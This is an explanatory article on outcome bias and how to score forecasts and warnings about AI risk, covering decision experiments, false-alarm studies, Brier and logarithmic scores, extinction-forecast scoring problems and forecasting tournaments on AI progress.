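# Outcome bias in scoring AI risk forecasts and warnings

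## What outcome bias is and how it affects the judging of forecasts

People often judge those who warn of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by whether the harm has happened yet. Suppose a forecaster says in January that there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack shutting down a national power grid before the end of the year. The year ends without such an attack, and people say the forecaster was wrong, even though the forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance. If 10% was a good estimate, nine in ten such years would end without an attack.

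Outcome bias is the mistake of giving an outcome more weight in judging a decision or forecast than it deserves as evidence of how good the decision or forecast was when it was made. The bias can make forecasters look better or worse than they should. For example, someone who said in January that the grid was perfectly safe looks vindicated if the year passes without a grid failure, even if their reasoning was poor.

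Some of the confusion comes from treating forecasts, warnings and policy proposals as the same thing. A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. It is judged by its accuracy, which requires a scoring formula and preferably a good number of forecasts. A warning is a call to act against a possible harm, and it can be justified even when the harm is unlikely. If an attack would cause a blackout costing $10 billion, a 10% chance of attack is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a $200 million precaution that would reliably prevent the blackout is worth buying, even in the nine years out of ten when no attack would have come. A policy proposal names a particular measure, and it is judged by what that measure would change and how much it would cost. If the $200 million only reduced the chance of attack from 10% to 9%, it would save $100 million in expectation,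 and someone who accepted both the forecast and the warning could reasonably reject the proposal. If December ends without an attack, that is weak evidence about the forecast and doesn't by itself show whether the warning or the proposal was justified.

### Experiments on decisions

A judge who sees how a decision turned out may reasonably use the result to guess what the decision maker knew. To test for outcome bias without this complication, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave their judges everything the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and varied only the result. Fixing the probabilities also separated outcome bias from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once an event has happened, how probable it had looked beforehand.

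In the first of their five studies, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. Students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and both versions equally in the rest. The design probably reduced the effect, since each student saw both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

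Participants judging medical cases might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so in later studies Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated a man who gave up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even rated a man who took the sure $200 lower when they learned that the gamble would have paid off. In another study, outcomes also affected predictions of a physician's future competence, although participants knew that other staff carried out the procedures. That effect was small, about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale.

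The most telling of the five studies used two decks of cards. One deck was half red, nobody knew the mix in the other, and a red card won $20. Some of the 111 students read about a classmate who drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a loss but was the weaker choice after a win, because drawing a red card is a reason to think the unknown deck has more red cards. The students nevertheless tended to favor the classmate who made the worse decision. Among those who read of wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who read of losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

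Believing that the outcome should not count did little to prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in the first study whether it should count. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias.

The first study tested only twenty students, but later researchers have cited its finding more than a thousand times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, therefore repeated the study with 692 online participants, after registering their hypotheses and analyses. They used only the bypass case and showed each participant a single version, which is closer to real life, where a judge sees only one outcome. The difference in ratings between success and failure was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in 1988. Aiyer and colleagues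 caution against reading much into the increase, because effect sizes from the two designs are hard to compare and the bypass case may simply be effective at producing the bias.

Most participants in the replication thought that the outcome should count, whereas the handful of students in 1988 had said it should not. The 44 participants who thought it should not still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. As in the original study, the gap was wider for physicians' decisions than for patients'. Some participants may have supposed that a physician knows more about a patient's chances than the 8% figure, in which case part of their response was a fair inference. Given the roulette wheel, that can hardly explain the whole gap. Neither study included a group who learned no outcome, so these data can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

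### From decisions to forecasts

Unlike a surgical decision, a forecast gives a judge a number to compare with the result. INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) describes 16 studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago. Participants' satisfaction with a prediction fell sharply between exactly right and slightly wrong, but much less as the error grew further. A forecaster who gives a yes-or-no event a 10% probability can never be exactly right, so judging forecasts this way puts anyone who honestly reports uncertainty at a disadvantage.

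Laypeople also tend to prefer a forecaster who picked the winner over one whose prediction was closer to the actual result. Suppose one pundit predicts that Smith will win an election by 9 points, another predicts that Jones will win by 1, and Smith wins by 3. The first pundit was off by 6 points and the second by 4, yet people rate the first more highly. This preference held across fifteen studies, and it weakened when the researchers made the winner matter less, for instance by asking about the score at half-time instead of the final result.

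Rewarding forecasters for naming the winner can be a mistake even if all anyone wants to know is who will win, because people usually rate forecasters to decide whom to trust next time. In a simulation with professional American football forecasts, those who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next one than those who had come closer on the margin. That is a small difference from one sport.

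In one of the fifteen studies, chance decided the winner. Participants read that there was a 60% chance of rain on election day in the area where most of one candidate's supporters lived, and that rain would keep many of them at home. No rain fell, and the candidate won by 2 points. Participants still preferred the forecaster who had predicted a 9-point win for that candidate to the one who had predicted a 1-point loss. The researchers interpreted this as rewarding luck. However, participants did not know what either forecaster had assumed about the weather. One of them might have had good reason to expect a dry day, in which case participants would have been rewarding judgement. This objection weakens the claim that skill could have played no part, but it doesn't affect the finding that participants generally preferred forecasters who picked the winner.

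The wording of a forecast also affects how much credit the forecaster gets. In an experiment with 258 participants, a financial adviser described a large rise in a stock either as "unlikely" or as having "about a 20% chance". Participants took the two phrases to mean roughly the same thing. Yet the adviser who gave the number kept more credibility when the stock rose, and the one who said "unlikely" kept more when it fell. The likely reason is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" directs it to the event happening. The choice between "likely" and "about a 70% chance", which both direct attention to the event happening, made no difference. By the same logic, a researcher who speaks of "a 10% chance of catastrophe" should get less credit in a year without a catastrophe than one who calls catastrophe "unlikely", even if they hold the same view. This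 is a guess, though a natural one, because the experiment was about a stock forecast.

### Whether false alarms wear out the listener

People may stop listening to warnings after repeated false alarms. A false alarm here is a warning that was not followed by the harm it named, whether or not it was reasonable to give. People dispute which past warnings about AI were false alarms. Tornado warnings offer cleaner data because the US National Weather Service records whether a tornado touched down in the warned area during the warned period. Roughly three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

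*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 residents of counties that had recently had a tornado warning. The higher the county's actual share of false alarms, the less likely people were to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter) found more tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 where false alarms were more common.

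Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), however, found no such link in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents acted, and those who thought false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44.3% also said they would be more critical of it.

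The surveys conflict less than they appear to. In the southeastern counties, nearly nine in ten warnings were false alarms on average, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been one, which left little variation in which an effect could appear. What people say they will do after a false alarm is also weaker evidence than what they did in a storm, and Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of the event. Their result is odd, however, because residents' beliefs about how often false alarms occurred neither tracked the real rate nor predicted what they did. Nearly two thirds of residents put the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale.

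In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer aid, and varied how often the aid gave false alarms. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the 354 participants complied moderately less when false alarms were more frequent. Lim and colleagues note that lowering the false-alarm rate in the same experiment did not significantly improve compliance.

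So the effect is probably real in some settings but smaller than the fable suggests, and people's understanding of warnings may limit it. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) summarizes the research as finding that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response as long as they understand the basis for the warning. Many of the tornado respondents distinguished, without being prompted, between unjustified warnings and justified warnings of events that did not happen.

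People find it harder to distinguish between types of error. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked laboratory participants what they would pay for warning signals of differing reliability. The answers fitted a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and missed disasters as the same kind of error. That rule leads to serious mistakes when the harm is far greater than the burden of the precaution.

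### When the outcome is fair evidence

A resident who pays less attention to a siren after a run of false alarms isn't necessarily biased, because the resident may have learned something true about the siren. Baron and Hershey accept this, and they use card decks to show when an outcome is informative. Drawing a red card from a deck known to be half red gives no new information about the deck. But if the mix is unknown and every mix seemed equally likely beforehand, one red card raises the best estimate of the red share from a half to about two thirds.

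A judge seldom knows everything a forecaster knew, so the outcome is evidence of what the forecaster knew. Baron and Hershey give the example of a space-shuttle accident, where someone who knows only that the shuttle was lost is right to suspect a bad decision, at least until an inquiry reports. The outcome is stronger evidence when more remains hidden. If a forecaster has published the data and argument behind a 10% estimate, a judge can examine them directly, and a single year without the predicted event adds little. If an employee of an AI company cites internal tests that nobody outside can see, the outcome is one of the few checks available and should carry more weight, whether the employee was raising an alarm or offering reassurance. According to Baron and Hershey, it should carry still more when the person has a motive to mislead others about what they know. Outcome bias is giving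 the outcome more weight than these considerations justify, and people in Baron and Hershey's experiments did so even when nothing was hidden.

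## Scoring a probability against one outcome or none

If a forecast is definite enough to score, simple arithmetic shows how much one outcome can reveal about it. Many public statements about AI risk are too vague for that. Before scoring a forecast, a judge should write down the event, the deadline and any conditions, and then check that the question is due, meaning that the event has happened or the deadline has passed.

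For the forecast about the power grid, the event might be a blackout across most of the country, caused by attackers who used AI, and the deadline is December 31. A sensible condition would cancel the forecast if the grid operator installs major new defenses, since a warning that people act on may prevent the harm.

Few well-known estimates include enough detail to be scored. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Coxon named an event and a deadline but no probability, so the statement is a warning that nobody can score as a forecast.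 Hubinger came much closer to a forecast that can be scored, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. But "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and Hubinger did not say whether the figure allows for governments slowing AI development.

Comparing probability estimates can mislead when they refer to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction beside a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's estimate was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

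### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both.

Suppose one forecaster gives the grid attack a 10% chance and another gives it 1%.

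| | 10% forecaster | 1% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no attack | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score, attack | 0.81 | 0.9801 |
| Expected Brier score if the true chance is 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0981 |
| Logarithmic score, no attack | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic score, attack | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Expected logarithmic score if the true chance is 10% | 0.325 | 0.470 |

If the year ends without an attack, the 1% forecaster scores better under either rule. If the true chance of an attack was 10%, this happens nine times in ten, even though the 10% forecaster was the better of the two. The 10% forecaster does have the better expected score, which is an average that gives 90% weight to the score for a year without an attack and 10% to the score for a year with one.

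Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well, and both rules meet that standard. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only (p − q)², which is zero only when p equals q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) reaches the same result by calculus. For someone who believes 10%, the lowest possible expected score is 0.09, and reporting 1% instead adds 0.0081.

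Squaring the gap between probability and outcome matters because the unsquared gap would reward forecasters for rounding small risks down to zero. Someone who believed the probability was 10% would expect a score of 0.18 from reporting 10%, but a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.10 from reporting 0%.

Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can still disagree about which of two mistaken forecasters is better, even after unlimited data. If the true chance of an attack were 5%, the 1% forecaster would have the better expected Brier score and the 10% forecaster the better expected logarithmic score. This happens because the logarithmic score penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it 0%. Anyone comparing forecasters should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

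A score also means little without something to compare it with. Someone who knows nothing about the questions can guarantee a Brier score of 0.25 by answering 50% to every one. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines an oracle that boasts of an average score of 0.085. The post shows that even an ideal forecaster would average 0.085 if every event had about a 9% chance of happening, so the oracle's low score may be due more to the questions than to its skill.

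### How much one quiet year can show

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. The 1% forecaster gave a quiet year a 99% chance and the 10% forecaster gave it 90%, so a quiet year favors the 1% forecaster by 0.99/0.90, or 1.10 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the 1% forecaster a 52% chance of being right.

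Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so about 32 independent quiet years would favor the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1. A single attack would favor the 10% forecaster by 10 to 1 and cancel out about 24 quiet years. The logarithmic score follows the same arithmetic, since the gap between the two forecasters' scores after a quiet year is the logarithm of that year's ratio, 1.10.

Treating forecasts as independent is a strong assumption. Thirty-two forecasts about attacks on 32 national grids in the same year might all depend on whether that year's AI models are good at breaking into control systems. If the models are poor at it, all 32 grids stay up for the same reason, and the 32 outcomes together may provide little more evidence than one of them would.

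### Quiet years before a deadline

The deadline for Hubinger's question is September 2036. Three years without disaster would barely distinguish someone who said exactly 10% from someone who said 1%. If the risk is the same every year, the 10% forecast implies a 96.9% chance that humanity gets through the first three years, and the 1% forecast implies 99.7%. The ratio is about 1.03 to 1, which would move a reader undecided between the two forecasts from 50% to just under 51% in favor of the 1% forecast.

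The evidence is weaker still if the risk comes late in the decade, as someone who fears AI systems far more capable than today's might expect. If only a tenth of the risk falls in the first three years, the ratio drops to about 1.01. If all of it falls in those years, three years without a disaster are as strong evidence as a whole decade without one, at 1.10 to 1. Forecasters should therefore say when they expect the danger as well as how large it is. Otherwise someone who expected disaster by 2029 can claim in 2030 to have meant the 2030s.

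A forecaster should also update the probability for the time remaining as years pass without the event. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years becomes about 7% after three years, because only seven are left. Lowering the figure to 7% doesn't mean the original forecast was wrong. Repeating "10% within a decade" every year isn't necessarily an error either, but each repetition is a new forecast with a later deadline, so a judge should record it separately.

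### When only survivors keep score

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Any Brier score that someone reads for a forecast of human extinction from AI will therefore come from a world where it didn't happen, and the score will be p², where p is the forecast probability. Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecast of 1% will score better than one of 10%, and 0% will score best. Even someone who believed that extinction was 90% likely would get the best score anyone could read by saying 0%.

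*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. Forecasters then get the best expected score by multiplying their real probability for each outcome by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For example, if survival has a weight of one and extinction a weight of zero, a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction does best by reporting 0%.

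Lerch and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, that people tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster. In a simulation, they created a deliberately bad forecast by always adding 2.5 to the best available one. Over all cases, the bad forecast had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for the good one. When they counted only the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, after the financial crisis of 2007–08, people credited superior ability to economists who had predicted it.

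Judging forecasters after ordinary disasters therefore favors those who always warn, but judging extinction forecasts favors those who always reassure, because anyone doing the judging has survived. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their stated probability and checking how often the events in each group happened. This works for earthquakes and recessions, where somebody records the result either way, but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to record it.

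*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment from Metaculus that the best strategy on its extinction question is to enter the lowest possible probability, since nobody will care about the score if humanity dies out. The comment doesn't show that many forecasters do this, and someone who wants to get the answer right has a reason to be honest under any scoring rule. Survivors could still treat ten quiet years as evidence worth 1.10 to 1, but they shouldn't take a forecaster's excellent score on the question as a sign of skill.

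Judges can instead score forecasts of smaller disasters, which people would survive to check the forecasts. They can also score forecasters on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' judgments, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

If outcomes can't test an extinction forecast, readers need some other reason to trust it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that there isn't one. They think people are free to make such forecasts, but governments shouldn't restrict what people may do based on numbers that nobody can justify to those affected.

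An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to thousands of similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which nobody has seen hit the Earth, by combining physics with records of many small impacts. No comparable theory exists for the development of AI or for how governments will respond to it. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. In one 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

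Survey answers also seem unstable. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Hubinger's figure is close to one from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked about this happening because humans lost control of AI. Since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, the second figure should not have been higher than the first.

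Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't justify trusting these forecasts. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overestimates every rarer risk. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably who was better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

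That conclusion is too strong. The required numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference on the rare ones. A judge who looked only at the forecasts of 1% would need far fewer. If the true chances were one in a million, about 300 independent non-events would favor that figure over 1% by 20 to 1. But nobody can observe 300 independent chances of extinction by AI, and a record on other rare events helps only if the skill carries over. The lack of comparable cases is therefore the stronger part of their argument.

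Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause in AI safety circles. They add that the infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the top of their range. Nobody could apply that penalty after human extinction, though the argument may hold for disasters with survivors.

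Uncertainty can also raise an estimate for good reason. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9% should say 10%, the average. Axios notes that inside AI labs, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should look for policies that would also do well if the risk is high. The same reasoning counts against a confident estimate of 0.01%, which has no more support from past cases or theory than an estimate of 10%.

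An example in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) shows the difference between having evidence against something and merely lacking evidence for it. Someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports only a 1/6 degree of confidence that a star will come up, but as many as four sides could have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. A guess based on the visible sides would be 1/3. Similarly, a 1% estimate of catastrophe might come from strong evidence that AI will stay under control, or from seeing very little evidence either way, in which case catastrophe remains quite plausible.

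Lohn recommends asking experts to rate the evidence for catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. This makes disagreements clearer but doesn't produce a reliable number. When Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, the result ranges from 3% to 32%, depending on the method and on whether the remaining 85% and 80% count as ignorance or as evidence against catastrophe.

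Narayanan and Kapoor establish that Hubinger's 10% is a judgment, not a measurement, and that a government shouldn't treat it like an accident rate, but they don't show that the risk is low. In a footnote they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but isn't evidence about the risk. The reply shows that low estimates need justifying too, without showing that any particular restriction would help. Another reader of the essay pointed out that both sides face a difficulty, because the probability of a catastrophe doesn't show how much a policy would change it. If people would almost certainly deflect an incoming asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection program.

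Some decisions don't require an exact probability. The $200 million precaution against a $10 billion blackout is worth buying at any probability above 2%, so people who say 3% and 30% can agree to buy it. The forecasters who say 10% and 1% would disagree about buying it, and one year without a blackout should do little to change either's mind.

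## Using track records on questions that have resolved

Hundreds of outcomes can reveal much more about a forecaster than one can. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built a research program on this idea. His team competed in tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored, giving probabilities for events such as the collapse of Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria in 2013. The questions resolved soon enough for the sponsors to score everyone. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's average Brier scores were 25–70% lower than those of the control group, rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Researchers call the most accurate generalists from such tournaments superforecasters.

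Asking superforecasters about extinction by AI assumes that their skill carries over to much rarer and more distant events. The forecasting tournaments provide little evidence of that, because the organizers chose events they thought had a 10–90% chance of happening. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that nobody had tested superforecasters on rare extreme events, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their advantage to shrink toward zero as events become rarer.

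A small study offers some evidence about how well people forecast distant events. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last deadlines passed in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, though the researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, unlike AI. The specialists' advantage disappeared when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, which shows that even a 25-year record can depend on whether one rare event occurred.

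### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. Participants debated in teams and could win prizes for persuasive explanations.

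Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The question defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000. Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's view.

The experts' 3% may not represent AI experts in general. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

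By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
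| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than happened, but the experts came closer on all four results. If the results were independent, together they would favor the experts by roughly 65 to 1. They probably aren't, because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Together they may favor the experts by little more than the 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 that each result would alone.

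Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there they were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A formula that always predicts no change does well on such questions but would miss every disaster. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to trust a group's median over a single forecaster.

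The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so these results give no reason to favor either 0.38% or 3% on the grounds that the people who hold that view are better forecasters. But they don't show that the two estimates are equally good, or that short-range skill is useless over longer periods. No one knows the long-run answers yet, and a modest relationship could easily go undetected with 38 questions, only some of them about AI.

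People who disagree about 2100 may agree about next year, in which case next year's results can't show who is right about 2100. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when results are less likely to embarrass them. Another explanation is that the two sides expect similar progress at first but disagree about what much more powerful AI would do. More questions from the study's forecasting tournament resolve in 2030, when forecasts can be tested over about eight years.

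### Later forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

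Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

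Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of these problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

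A median date of 2054 doesn't mean researchers ruled out 2026, so the survey's miss is harder to score than Todd's own. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, a view that fast progress supports. The comparison is still evidence against dismissing company leaders' forecasts of capabilities as hype. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts of AI's effects on society. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

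The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, shows how much the verdict on a forecast can depend on when and how it is scored. The scenario describes AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its early predictions with what happened, and the project returned to the question in November.

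| Date of grading | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Overall pace on numerical predictions | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| February 2026 | Median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| February 2026 | Length of coding tasks AI can do, against the published graph | 66% |
| February 2026 | The same, against the path the model should have given | 104% |
| July 2026 | Overall pace, preliminary update | About 75% |
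| November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up AI progress | Five months ahead of the scenario |

The two results for coding tasks differ because the published graph contained an error. A critic could reasonably grade the graph that readers saw, or use the corrected path to judge the underlying model.

The November result comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so the five-month figure is very uncertain. It also covers only one company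 and one measure, and does not offset the slower results on other measures.

The project's members are grading their own work and decide which predictions to count and how to average them. In their favor, they published the individual results and used the less flattering 65% as their headline figure. They also reported that, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4%. So although the 2025 scenario looks good on this measure, their forecasts from August 2026 look too slow.

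### A record on capabilities is not a record on harm

A forecast that AI will cause a disaster depends on how capable AI becomes and on what happens once it is that capable. Good predictions of test scores provide evidence only about the first, so people who predicted fast AI progress could still be wrong about catastrophe.

Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a 2025 survey in which 421 people forecast AI test scores and wider effects. Most respondents were worried about AI, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts were close on four of five tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%.

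The forecasters were less accurate about AI's wider effects. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did. That rating measures what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone has been harmed, so a worried forecaster who predicted it correctly would still have no track record of predicting harm.

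In a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070. The answers help show how much of the disagreement about extinction comes from different expectations of progress. Among those who answered, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who now expect faster progress should therefore probably raise their estimates, but the experts' median was still six times as high when both groups made the same assumption.

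### Scoring forecasters on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters feedback on distant questions before the answers are known. In the method Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*, organizers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and those who come closest earn the most. If people expect the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

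The method rewards agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. If both teams put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 10%, everyone gets a perfect score. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold. Someone who predicted that figure would have looked very skilled by this standard, although AI went on to win gold.

The method also gives people a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams, since someone on the other team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help with confidential tests at an AI company, which no outsider can find.

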